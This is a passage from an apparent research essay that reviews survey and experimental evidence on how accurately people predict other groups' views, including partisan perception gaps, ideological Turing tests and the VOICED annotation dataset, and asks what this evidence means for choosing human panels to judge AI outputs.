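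People also overestimate how much the other side dislikes them. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people and a second sample of 2,707. Members of each party rated how much they liked the other party and how evolved and civilized they considered its members, then guessed how the average opponent would rate them. Each side imagined about twice as much dislike and dehumanization as there was, according to members of the research team in Behavioral Scientist's *The Divide Between Political Parties Feels Big*. At least 70% of each party overestimated this hostility, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*.

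These are meta-perceptions, so they are only indirect evidence about the proposal. But Moore-Berg's team also asked about border policy, on a scale from 0 (completely closed) to 100 (completely open). Republicans averaged 25 and Democrats 61, and both sides thought the divide was about twice as wide, which is false polarization about an actual policy. Such direct comparisons are rarer than the size of the literature suggests. *The evolving study of political polarization*, a 2026 review, notes that psychologists studying polarization seldom compare policy preferences and more often study feelings and meta-perceptions.

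The pattern also appears outside elections. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) describes research in which large majorities of both Jews and Arabs opposed violence, while each group thought the other was much less opposed. *Misperceptions About Others* (2022), Leonardo Bursztyn and David Yang's review of 79 papers on such errors, found that most people tend to err in the same direction on a given question, and that they make larger errors about other groups than about their own.

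### How much of the error comes from the questions

Critics have offered several reasons to think that people understand each other better than these numbers suggest.

The researchers chose the survey statements, and More in Common concedes that other statements would probably have produced different gaps between estimated and actual views. It considers the exact size of the gaps less important than which people have larger ones. It counted a view as "extreme" if the opposing party would call it that. For example, a Republican who denied that racism still exists held an extreme view because 95% of Democrats see racism as at least a somewhat serious problem. The headline result, that partisans think 55% of their opponents hold extreme views when about 30% do, depends on this definition.

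A deeper criticism is that people pull all uncertain percentages toward the middle. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, noted that Americans greatly overestimate how many of their fellow citizens are immigrants, Muslim or Latino, but underestimate how many are white or Christian. Xenophobia might explain why people overestimate the number of immigrants, but the pull toward the middle explains both kinds of error. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition*, made the argument again about estimates of the size of minority groups.

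In a simplified version, someone with a vague impression of a percentage averages it with a starting guess of 50%. A true 90% then becomes a guess of 70%, 10% becomes 30%, and 50% stays the same. This is reasonable when you know little, and it resembles Cronbach's advice to shrink badly informed predictions. A developer who knew that a candidate always did this could easily recover the true percentages by doubling each guess's distance from 50%.

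More in Common's figures partly fit this explanation. The guesses were nearly perfect on Trump's flaws and climate change, where the true shares were 48% and 46%, and worst where the true share was 85%. Across the 14 statements, the true shares ranged from 46% to 85%, while the other party's guesses stayed between 37% and 54%. But a pull toward 50% can't move a guess from above 50% to below it. On 12 of the statements, a majority of the party held the mainstream view, and on nine of those the other party guessed that only a minority did. The most ideological segments were even less accurate. Progressive Activists thought 26% of Republicans would call many Muslims good Americans, when 70% did. The pull could produce such guesses only if people started from a figure well below 50%, which would mean they expected the worst of the other side before thinking about the question.

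Errors about who belongs to each party are similarly mixed. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood studied what Americans believe about the makeup of the two parties. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports that people in that study guessed that 32% of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual, when 6% are, and that 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year, when 2.2% do. A pull toward the middle would inflate both guesses, but on its own it should leave the rarer trait with the lower guess. Here the rarer trait got the higher one, probably partly because of the image of the rich Republican.

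Survey respondents may also be expressing loyalty to their side instead of reporting what they think. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, tested this in 2024 by offering some participants money for accuracy. In some cases, those participants placed the average partisan at a less extreme position than unpaid participants did. Candidates taking a selection test would have a similar incentive to be accurate, because they want the seat, so the surveys may somewhat understate how accurate they would be. The incentive would disappear once they had the job, unless the developer kept scoring them.

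The size of the error also depends on how the question is asked. Most studies, including Moore-Berg's, ask where the "average" opponent stands. Dias and colleagues randomly assigned people either to answer that question or to place 20 tokens, each representing one Democrat or Republican, along an 11-point scale. On abortion, border control and gun control, people who gave a single number estimated a gap of 5.7 to 6.4 points between the parties, while those who placed tokens estimated 4.8 to 5.2. The true gap was 3.0 to 3.7 points. People tended to place the extreme tokens first, so a quick answer may reflect the vocal partisans who come to mind most easily, while a longer task gives people time to think of moderates.

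In a separate sample of 2,069 people, matched to the adult population on age, sex, education, region and race, the token task showed almost no exaggeration of the average partisan's position. Dias and colleagues concluded that earlier evidence of exaggeration may be partly due to how the question was asked. The question doesn't explain all of the exaggeration, because participants in the format experiment still overestimated the gap by more than a point when they used tokens. Those participants came from online crowdwork platforms, as do many AI annotators.

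The poll that supplies the correct answers can also be wrong. The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party “the Enemy”?* reports More in Common's warning that surveys inflate support for political violence when they don't define violence or separate attacks on people from attacks on property. When pollsters ask specifically about violence against supporters of the other party's presidential candidate, nearly everyone says it is unjustified. A developer that scored potential overseers against a vaguely worded poll would reward those who overestimate their opponents' support for violence.

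### Knowing the average but missing the spread

The largest error Dias and colleagues found was that people underestimated how much attitudes vary within a group. Across five studies with 9,405 participants, people placed their tokens too close together, with a standard deviation less than half the real one. Democrats underestimated the standard deviation of Republicans' attitudes by 1.46 points on the 11-point scale, and Republicans underestimated that of Democrats by 1.59. They were nearly as wrong about their own parties, by 1.37 and 1.55 points respectively. Neither payment nor skill with numbers reduced this error, although the most numerate people placed the average about half a point closer to the truth than the least numerate.

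This would matter on an oversight panel because decisions often depend on the people whose views are far from the average. Suppose abortion opponents rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and anyone who rates it below 3 finds it seriously objectionable. If the ratings follow a bell curve, 16% of the group would find it seriously objectionable. A panel member who knows the mean exactly but thinks the standard deviation is 1.5 would predict about 2%. Relying on this prediction, the developer would release an answer that offends one opponent in six.

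Pooling people's estimates can hide the fact that each estimate is too narrow. When Dias and colleagues combined the tokens from all their participants, the result looked quite like the real distribution, because different people had put their narrow piles in different places. Ten panel members selected for knowing the average would put their narrow piles in the same place, so their pooled answers would still make the group look more united than it is. A developer can guard against this by scoring candidates on the whole distribution, or on the share of people past a cutoff, as well as on the average.

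People also misjudge their own groups. In *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance*, a 2025 paper with 7,082 participants, Democrats and Republicans both thought their fellow partisans were more extreme than they actually were, especially in their opposition to bipartisan cooperation and friendships. Ruggeri and colleagues found a smaller error of the same kind in their international data. This error affects a panel that asks its one evangelical member what evangelicals think, but not a quota panel whose members judge only for themselves.

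### Following the differences while getting the level wrong

A study of Syrian refugees shows why Cronbach wanted to score elevation separately from the rest of a judge's error. Webber (2023) and four colleagues surveyed 1,360 refugees and 1,441 members of their host communities in Lebanon, Jordan, Germany and the Netherlands. Both groups used a five-point scale to rate how the hosts saw refugees on six traits, including competence, morality and dangerousness.

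The refugees' guesses followed the real differences in the hosts' ratings fairly well. Where the hosts' ratings were one point more negative, the guesses were 0.65 points more negative on average. But the guesses were 0.63 points too positive overall, while researchers usually find that political partisans' guesses are too negative.

Two features of the study weaken it as evidence about accuracy. The hosts rated how their community saw refugees rather than giving their own opinions. If hosts exaggerate their neighbors' hostility, as partisans do, the refugees may have been less naive than they appear. The tracking also failed on two of the six traits, sociability and morality, where refugees' guesses ran in the wrong direction. With only four countries to compare, though, the result for any single trait is fragile.

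In More in Common's averages, Democrats' guesses about Republicans correlate with the true shares at about 0.55 across seven statements, and Republicans' guesses about Democrats correlate at about 0.76 across another seven. The Republicans missed by more but tracked the differences between statements better, like Omar in the invented example. With so few statements, these correlations are rough.

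Any correction for level would have to be specific to the target group. Partisans expect too much hostility, while these refugees expected too little, so a correction learned from Democrats and Republicans could make refugees' predictions about their hosts worse. Webber and colleagues also cite studies of men and women, age groups, and religious and non-religious people in which participants did not consistently overestimate negativity.

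### Who makes the largest errors

The surveys give little support for choosing overseers by education or political involvement. In the More in Common data, the three most partisan segments had an average gap of 29 points, compared with 16 for everyone else. The Politically Disengaged had the smallest gap, though they were also the least educated and least informed about politics.

The online summary of More in Common's *The Perception Gap* lists other traits associated with larger errors. People who followed the news "most of the time" were nearly three times as far off as those who followed it "only now and then." The gap was 29 points for people who shared political posts on social media and 18 for those who didn't. Democrats with a postgraduate degree were three times as far off as Democrats who hadn't finished high school, while education made no such difference among Republicans. More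 in Common suspects this is because highly educated Democrats were the most likely to have mostly like-minded friends.

Nobody has shown that degrees or newspapers cause these errors. That matters little for selection, since a developer only needs to know which candidates are likely to be wrong. Causes matter more after the appointment, because if following politics more closely makes people worse at predicting other groups' judgments, a job that requires it could make good predictors less accurate. In *Why partisans feel hated*, Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024) used a panel of people interviewed repeatedly around the 2020 election. They found that the factors distinguishing people who feel more hated from people who feel less hated weren't the same as those that accompany a change in one person's beliefs.

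The evidence on news is also more mixed than More in Common's summary implies. PsyPost's *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides* reports a study by Rasul and Moore-Berg that found no significant overall link between following one's own side's news and feeling disliked by the other side. People who followed the other side's news believed that side viewed them more favorably, which surprised the researchers. The study measured beliefs about being disliked, not guesses about policy views, so it doesn't directly contradict More in Common. Still, it suggests that a developer should ask candidates which news they read as well as how much.

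The Politically Disengaged, the least informed segment, were the most accurate, with errors about a third the size of the most ideological segments'. More in Common argues that poor numeracy therefore can't fully explain the errors. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have done about as well as the less partisan two-thirds of Americans, but the Politically Disengaged did better than that, so they weren't only guessing blindly. They may have lacked the partisans' distorted picture of opponents without having a detailed picture of their own. If so, they would be good at estimating opponents' overall level of agreement but possibly no better than anyone else at telling which of two answers opponents would dislike more.

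In Webber's study, refugees who felt anxious about dealing with their hosts followed the hosts' ratings more closely than average, and those who identified most strongly as Syrian followed them less closely. People who have reason to worry about another group's opinion may pay more attention to it, although the study can't show that this is the cause.

### From population averages to the best individuals

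A candidate's partisanship or education is a weak guide to how accurately they predict other groups' judgments, and a poor substitute for testing them. Yudkin and colleagues scored each partisan on how many partisan views they held and compared that score with the size of their perception gap. The correlation was 0.10 for Democrats and 0.24 for Republicans, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in Democrats' errors and 6% in Republicans'. A developer that rejected every committed partisan would improve its pool slightly but exclude many good predictors. The same applies to rejecting people with postgraduate degrees.

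The average error also doesn't show how many good predictors exist. Suppose people overestimate opponents' hostility by 19 points on average. If individual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 12% of people are within 5 points of the truth, and a developer could fill a panel of ten from a hundred candidates. If the standard deviation is 5 points, only about one person in 400 is that close. Moore-Berg's data do show that not everyone errs in the same direction, since up to 30% of partisans didn't overestimate the other side's dislike. Some of them will have underestimated it instead.

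A wide range of scores wouldn't settle the matter either, because of the habits that Cronbach warned about. Someone who assumes that everyone is moderate would have done very well on More in Common's statements, because most of the true answers were moderate. They would do badly on a set where opponents really were hostile, so a selection test needs some items on which the moderate answer is wrong.

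## Experiments on whether some people read other groups better

Surveys mostly report averages, which don't show how much individuals differ in how well they predict other people's judgments, or whether someone who predicts well once will do so again. Psychology experiments address both questions better because they score each participant, but most ask participants to predict a single stranger's views instead of a group's.

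### Predicting a stranger's next answer

In *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025) showed American participants one opinion held by a real person and asked them to predict that person's answer to a related question. For example, participants learned that "Participant 437" strongly disagreed that their own gender was superior, then predicted how far this person would agree that society should stop prejudice from depriving anyone of a job. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and only an exact match counted as correct, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

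Participants also gave their own opinion on the first statement in each pair. The researchers classed the stranger as in-group if the participant's opinion was within one point of the stranger's, and as out-group otherwise.

Across 56 predictions, participants were right 44% of the time about people who agreed with them and 38% of the time about people who disagreed. They were almost equally confident about both, at 73 and 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy, at about 0.3 for people who agreed with them and about 0.16 for people who disagreed. A developer therefore couldn't use panel members' confidence to decide which of their predictions about the other side to trust.

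Lack of interest doesn't seem to explain the lower accuracy. In 2024 the same research group published two similar studies of 128 Americans each, which Nautilus covered. Participants could ask for more information about a stranger before predicting the stranger's beliefs. They asked for at least as much about people they disagreed with as about people they agreed with, but were still less accurate about the people they disagreed with and less aware of how accurate they were.

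The 2025 task was easier than an overseer's job. The researchers chose strangers whose answers were the most common among 703 survey respondents, so a participant who always knew the most common answer could have scored 100% without knowing anything about a particular group. An overseer would often have to predict the judgments of groups with unusual views. The out-group was also a weak one, because a single disagreement put a stranger in it, and groups such as atheists and evangelical Christians differ by much more than that.

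Individual scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for predictions about people who disagreed. Luck could have produced much of this spread. Participants made different numbers of these predictions, depending on their own opinions. For someone with a 38% chance of being right each time, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 12.5 points over 15 predictions, which is nearly the whole observed spread. Over 30 predictions it gives about 9 points, or slightly under half the observed variance, so real differences in skill could account for the rest. Payne and colleagues reported no measure of how consistent each person's accuracy was, so their results can't show how much of the spread was skill.

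### Guessing from one's own opinion

People may have been more accurate about those who agreed with them because they assumed that others think as they do, not because they had special insight into their own side. Answers to the two statements in each pair had an average correlation of 0.34. Someone who shares your opinion on the first statement is therefore more likely to share your opinion on the second, so if you predict your own answer, you will be right more often about people who agreed with you on the first.

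The same habit is behind the false consensus effect. Economists call it projection, and He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured its size. In September 2025, they had 300 Americans make nine choices, such as how many of 100 tokens, worth real money, to give to a stranger. The same people then predicted the average choice of the other participants. For each problem, the researchers fitted the line

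prediction = a + ρ × (own choice − average choice)

If ρ is 0, people's predictions are unrelated to their own choices. If it is 1, someone who gives 10 tokens more than average expects others to give 10 more too. The estimates ran from 0.22, for a game in which players cooperate or defect, to 0.59, for one of the giving problems. In the problem with 100 tokens, ρ was 0.55, so a person who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that others would give about 5.5 more.

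These figures are probably too low, because people sometimes make careless choices that poorly reflect what they prefer. When He and colleagues corrected for this using each person's choices in similar problems, the estimates for six of the problems rose to between 0.40 and 0.69.

Projection makes individuals' predictions vary widely even when the average prediction is accurate. In the problem with 100 tokens, participants gave away 20 on average, and their average prediction was 24. In a betting problem with 200 tokens, they bet 85 on average, and their average prediction was 84. Generous people guessed too high and selfish people too low, so their errors mostly canceled.

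These errors wouldn't cancel out on a panel of people who all think alike. Suppose ten panel members would each give away 40 tokens when the average person gives 20. With ρ at 0.55, each member would predict about 11 tokens more than a person of average generosity would, and so would the panel as a whole. This shared error gives a developer a reason to want members with different opinions, even when selecting them for accuracy. The size of the error on an oversight panel is uncertain, because the participants were predicting people in general. Supporters of legal abortion know that opponents disagree with them about abortion, so they may project their own views onto opponents less on that topic than on topics where they don't know what opponents think.

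Projection can also inflate scores on a selection test. A secular conservative who just gives their own opinions might predict evangelical Christians' views on taxes and gun control very well but do badly on school prayer. To detect this, a developer could ask candidates for their own judgment of every item and check whether their predictions follow it. The test should also include plenty of items on which the candidate and the target group disagree.

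Experience with AI may not reduce projection. In the main experiment, in January 2025, He and colleagues had a separate group of 300 people predict what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose when acting for a human user. They projected onto the model nearly as strongly as the later participants did onto other people. Those who had used AI tools more, or who spent longer on each prediction, did not project substantially less.

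### Whether instructions or feedback help

Telling panel members to put themselves in the other group's shoes may not help them predict its judgments. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this kind of instruction in 2018 and found that it didn't make people more accurate, while asking the other person what they thought did. Payne and colleagues, citing that work, add that the instruction may be especially unhelpful when the other person's views differ from one's own. This may be partly because people who imagine themselves in someone else's position project their own opinions onto that person.

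Polling or interviewing a group is the equivalent of asking the person. The developer has to poll the target groups anyway to score its candidates, and it could give the results to the people it appoints. They would then have some information about each group to reason from when a new item came up.

Payne and colleagues ran two experiments on whether feedback on past mistakes also helps. In the first, they divided 142 people into two groups with similar records on the 56 predictions. Both groups looked again at eight predictions they had gotten wrong, four of which were about people who disagreed with them. One group learned that these answers were wrong and saw the correct ones, while the other got no feedback. Everyone could then change 16 of their other predictions, eight of which were wrong.

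The feedback made people less confident in the other predictions, but no more accurate and no better at telling which of them were right. This is discouraging for an oversight panel, because training is useful only if it carries over to people and questions it didn't cover.

Still, the training was limited. Payne and colleagues point out that participants got feedback on only eight predictions, all of it negative, and may have assumed that their other answers were right. Feedback about whole groups could also work better than feedback about individuals. In a study Cronbach discussed, poor judges improved a lot after learning what percentage of people had passed a few test items. A percentage describes many people, so it is probably a better guide to the next item than one stranger's answer.

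The second experiment's result was more positive but less relevant to the proposal. Ninety new participants made 40 predictions, were told whether each one was right but not what the correct answer was, and could then change it. Accuracy rose both for predictions about people who agreed with the participant and for predictions about people who didn't.

Random guessing alone would have produced some improvement. A person who starts out 45% right can keep those answers and guess among the four remaining options for the rest, which gives 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 59%. Payne and colleagues calculated this figure for each participant and found that people did significantly better. But the options were in order, so someone who learned that "slightly agree" was wrong could sensibly try "strongly agree" without learning anything new about the stranger. The researchers also dropped the 13% of trials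 in which people kept an answer they knew was wrong, which made the final accuracy look higher. On a real panel, nobody could tell the members which of their new predictions were wrong without first polling the group.

Payne and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Marangoni and others in which people inferred what another person was thinking and feeling. Corrective feedback improved their inferences, but spending time with that person improved them more. People's estimates of their own accuracy did not correlate with their actual accuracy. If the same is true of groups, a developer should look for candidates who have spent years among the target group, but should still test them and ignore their opinion of their own skill.

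### Writing the other side's arguments

Other researchers have run ideological Turing tests, which the economist Bryan Caplan named in 2011 after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people to write arguments about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, 100 from each side of each debate. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people then rated how much they agreed with the arguments, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them.

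An imitation passed the strict test if a real supporter of the position gave it a 6 or 7, meaning "agree" or "strongly agree". It passed the relative test if it was rated at least as high as the average genuine argument for that position, rounded to the nearest point.

| Writers | Position they imitated | Average rating, genuine arguments | Average rating, imitations | Passed strict test | Passed relative test |
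|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers | For staying in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | For leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

Vegans did very badly on the strict test, but only because non-vegans were lukewarm about every argument against veganism, including those written by other non-vegans. Measured against genuine arguments, the vegans' imitations did about as well as any other group's. Imitations of both sides in the vaccine debate fell furthest short of genuine arguments.

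Before the raters saw the arguments, the researchers put them all into the first person and removed insults. One writer had described vaccine opponents as "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a first-person claim about becoming magnetic. The original wording would probably have revealed that some writers did not hold the views they were presenting.

Brand and colleagues expected people who often researched the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, to write better imitations, but found no evidence of this. On the strict test, people in the veganism debate who did more of either were less likely to pass. This fits More in Common's finding that Americans who followed the news most closely had some of the largest perception gaps. Having often argued with the other side is therefore not a good qualification for an overseer, though living among them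 might be.

People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. In the Brexit debate, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. In the veganism debate, 70% of those who passed the strict test rejected the idea that the other side was immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed it. Under the relative test, the figures were 58% and 56%. Differences of two or three percentage points would be almost useless for choosing individuals.

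Americans did even better at imitating the other party. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024) had 902 people write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half had to pose as members of the other party, and writers earned a bonus for convincing most of their readers. Another 746 partisans then tried to identify the fake statements, also for money, and did no better than chance, even when the writers claimed to belong to the readers' own party.

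A statistical model could identify about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes did contain clues that people didn't notice. The result therefore reflects the readers' failure to spot fakes as much as the writers' skill at imitation. This is a problem for any developer who hopes to use members of a group to judge whether a candidate understands that group.

The study also offers little help in identifying the best writers. Some statements were much more convincing than others, but writers' predictions of their own success did not correlate with how well they did. Strong partisans wrote fakes as well as moderates did. Age, race, gender, education and the politics of a writer's friends and family never changed performance by more than 5 percentage points.

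People have done worse in some other tests. Mastroianni and colleagues mention work by Mike Yeomans in which people did poorly at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. A 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons found that people exaggerated their opponents' views of the Vietnam War. Caplan's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley's account of it. Students who supported the war (hawks) or opposed it (doves) wrote statements they thought the typical hawk or dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements written for their own side.

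Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves and 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves. So only the doves clearly exaggerated their opponents' views, and not by much. The students' task resembles an overseer's more than the later tests do, because the students had to judge what the typical opponent would accept.

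### Why good imitators can be poor predictors

People with large perception gaps can pass these tests, because a writer needs only one argument that most of the other side would accept and can choose which one. Suppose a supporter of legal abortion believes that 70% of opponents want to jail women who have abortions, when the true figure is 15%. She could still pass as an opponent by writing, "I oppose abortion because life begins at conception."

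Brand and colleagues asked writers what the other side would say, not what its best argument was, because a random opponent is most likely to agree with a reason that opponents often give. A writer therefore needs to know which reasons are popular, but not whether 55% or 95% of the group would accept them, or anything about minority views within the group. An overseer needs to know both the level of agreement and the minority views, and can't avoid difficult questions, because the developer decides which items need a judgment.

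Mastroianni and colleagues instead explain the conflict with the surveys by citing two familiar criticisms of such surveys, that researchers choose the questions and that some respondents answer out of partisan dislike. Even if both criticisms are right, a writing test doesn't show whether someone can estimate percentages.

### Whether accuracy is a stable trait

Personality researchers have studied for decades whether some people are consistently better than others at judging personality, usually by comparing a judge's ratings of someone with that person's self-ratings. According to a news item from the Association for Psychological Science, most of this research suggested that people hardly differ in this skill and that the "good judge" was essentially a myth.

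Rogers and Biesanz (2019), in *Reassessing the good judge of personality*, challenged this with four large samples. They found that good judges do exist, but their advantage appears when they judge a "good target", meaning someone who gives clear and honest signs of what they are like. When the person gives few signs, even a talented judge has too little information to use.

Groups may vary in a similar way. Abortion opponents constantly campaign and write about their views, so an attentive outsider could learn a lot about them. Few groups have said much about AI agents that move patients' money, so someone excellent at predicting abortion opponents might do no better than anyone else on that subject. This is only an analogy, since the good-judge research is about individuals, but it suggests that accuracy would transfer worst to the new items for which a developer most needs a panel.

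The skill is also hard to measure. According to *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*, accuracy scores usually have low internal consistency, meaning that a person's score on one part of a test is a poor predictor of their score on the rest. One reason may be that researchers rarely choose targets for how easy they are to read, so some test items are practically unsolvable and add only noise. A developer could drop items on which candidates' scores seem random, but this would make the test less like the job if the job includes many such items.

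Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) developed a more realistic test in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*. They filmed mock job interviews and privately asked the interviewers and candidates what they were thinking, such as how well they believed the interview was going. Fifty-five participants aged 17 to 25 then watched the interviews and guessed the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants also rated each person's personality.

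Participants who judged personality more accurately also made better guesses about thoughts. But after allowing for errors about personality, participants' guesses about thoughts were almost 5 points too low on average, and each person's average typically differed from this by only about 3 points. Adding more participants of the same kind would have left most of this shared error in place.

Long and colleagues did not report whether the same people would do well on a second test, and they considered it an open question whether a general ability exists. Their results do allow a rough calculation for personality ratings. Differences between participants accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far the ratings missed. That sounds negligible, but averaging many judgments reduces the noise. If a fraction r of the variation in single judgments comes from differences between people, the reliability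 of an average of k judgments is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.06 and 40 judgments, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.7, which would be high enough to make a selection test worthwhile. But the formula assumes that each judgment provides independent evidence of skill, and these participants judged the same eight people repeatedly. Their scores could therefore be reliable for those eight people but useless for predicting how well the participants would judge anyone else.

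Theory also suggests that accuracy depends on the target. Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, argue that people predict someone's thoughts partly by working out what kind of mind that person has. For example, a suspicious person who can't find her ball is more likely to think that someone has stolen it. On this theory, accuracy depends on knowing how people vary and which traits go together. Long and colleagues found some support for this in that participants who knew better which personality traits tend to occur together also judged individuals more accurately on those traits.

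Part of that knowledge is general and would help with any target. The rest comes from experience with particular kinds of people, so a person could predict one group well and another badly. Brand and colleagues also doubt that open-mindedness is a fixed trait, and suggest that it depends on which people and arguments someone has encountered. Their experiment couldn't test this, because each person wrote about only one debate. Since a person's accuracy may vary in this way, there is another reason to score each target group and topic separately, although the extra polling makes the proposal more expensive.

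None of these experiments reports the correlation that matters most to the proposal, between a person's accuracy about one group and the same person's accuracy about another. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (Rau, Grosz and Back, 2025) describes a project that could provide something close to it, for predictions about individuals. Users of the project's phone app, Who Knows, watch a short video of a stranger, predict the stranger's answers to five questions on topics from values to trivia, and immediately find out which predictions were right. By fall 2024 the app had 9,671 users, and the most active can contribute several hundred judgments each. That is enough to check whether the same people do well across topics and kinds of stranger, and whether they improve with practice, both of which the paper lists as open questions.

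## Annotation studies in which raters answer for another group

Of the existing datasets, VOICED, released by Weerasooriya and colleagues, comes closest to the proposed selection test. It contains ratings of about 2,300 YouTube comments on political videos from CNN, MSNBC and Fox News. Roughly 750 Americans, split fairly evenly among Democrats, Republicans and Independents, rated the comments in batches of 30. For each comment, they judged how offensive it was and predicted the judgments of the other two groups. According to the *Dataset Card for VOICED Dataset*, half the comments are general, a quarter concern guns and a quarter concern abortion.

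Raters gave one answer for a whole group, not a percentage. A rater who thinks 55% of Republicans would take offense and one who thinks 95% would might both answer that Republicans would find the comment offensive.

To compare two groups, researchers can reduce each group's ratings of a comment to a single verdict, offensive or not. Weerasooriya and colleagues measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which shows how much more often two sets of verdicts agree than they would by chance:

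κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two groups each call half the comments offensive, they will agree on 50% of them by chance, which gives a kappa of 0. Agreeing on 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, and agreeing on all of them gives 1.

### Predictors who agree with each other and are wrong

The clearest warning for the proposal comes from the abortion comments. When Independents and Republicans predicted what Democrats would find offensive, their predictions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57. Agreement with Democrats' actual verdicts was 0.00 for Independents and −0.05 for Republicans. If each group had called half the comments offensive, the two groups of predictors would have agreed with each other on about 79 comments in 100 but matched Democrats on only about half. The raw match would be higher if Democrats found nearly every comment offensive, but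 the predictions still wouldn't help identify the exceptions.

In the dataset as a whole, Democrats and Independents also agreed about Republicans without predicting them well, but this case is more extreme. Weerasooriya and colleagues warn that this kind of agreement can mislead.

People can agree about a group because they all know it well or because they share a stereotype of it, so a developer can't validate a panel by checking whether its members agree.

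Screening raters for agreement could make a panel of predictors worse. Suppose a few of the Republicans in the study did understand how Democrats react to comments about abortion. They would have disagreed with most of the others predicting Democrats' reactions, so a quality check that removes outliers would have removed them. Developers already use agreement with other raters to choose annotators, which could exclude the accurate predictors the proposal is meant to find.

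Part of the mismatch could come from the Democrats' verdicts rather than the predictions. Raters within each group often disagreed, and only six or seven members of a group rated each comment, so another six or seven might have reached a different verdict. Suppose half the comments would offend 60% of Democrats, the other half would offend 40%, and seven Democrats rate each comment. The majority of the seven would match the majority of all Democrats only 71% of the time, so even someone who always knew what most Democrats thought would get a kappa of just 0.42.

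So all the kappas in this study probably understate how well people predict. But for an excellent predictor to score zero, Democrats would have to be almost evenly split on nearly every abortion comment. More likely, Independents and Republicans shared a mistaken idea of what offends Democrats about abortion.

### What happens on more divisive topics

Weerasooriya and colleagues found that the political groups disagreed considerably more about comments on abortion and guns than about general comments. This is the closest the study comes to testing panel members on easy items and then on hard ones. It suggests that a score earned on ordinary political comments would overstate how well a person does on the most divisive topics.

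Averages for whole groups can't show whether the people who predict best on general comments would also predict best on abortion. If everyone did worse on abortion but the ranking stayed the same, a test on general comments would still pick the right people, though they would be less accurate on abortion than on the test. If the ranking changed completely, the test would be useless for abortion.

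The abortion comments were also hard in a different way from the items a developer would worry about most, such as an AI agent moving a patient's money. The raters could learn from decades of public argument about abortion, and they had no reason in the study to slant their predictions.

### Using Independents as stand-ins

In Pandita and colleagues' 2024 reanalysis of VOICED, Independents were better stand-ins for Republicans than Democrats were. Independents' agreement with Republicans' majority verdicts was 0.354, compared with 0.247 for Democrats, on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

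Independents match Republicans' verdicts modestly more often than Democrats do. If the verdicts were evenly divided between offensive and inoffensive, Independents would match Republicans on about 68 comments in 100 and Democrats would match them on about 62. A developer that replaced its Republican raters with Independents would still get the wrong verdict on nearly a third of comments, although some of those mismatches would occur because only a few Republicans rated each comment.

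Stand-ins may also miss the coded insults that Pandita and colleagues warned about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) describes a related failure, "missed harm," in which people outside a group overlook something its members find harmful. It reports that missed harm was more common for content about Asian people, though not for every group.

An accuracy test could easily miss this blindness. Suppose a candidate is typically off by 10 points, and two of the 100 test items contain a coded insult that 80% of the target group would find offensive. The candidate doesn't recognize the insult and predicts 10%. Those two 70-point errors raise its mean absolute error from 10 points to only 11.2, which still looks good. Its mean squared error nearly doubles, from 0.010 to about 0.020, so a developer worried about coded insults has a good reason to use squared error.

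Neither score helps if the test contains no coded insults, and a developer who can't recognize them won't know to include any. Members of the targeted group would have to suggest the items, and keep suggesting more as people invent new coded insults. Otherwise, a panel with no members of the group could pass the original test and then get steadily worse at spotting these insults without anyone noticing.

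VOICED can't show how often this would happen, because its three target groups are all large and the coded insults that worried Pandita and colleagues are aimed at small ones. Majority verdicts can also hide the problem inside a group. If only two of seven members recognize an insult, the group's verdict is "inoffensive", and an outsider who missed the insult gets credit for an accurate prediction.

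### Why the two analyses blame different parties

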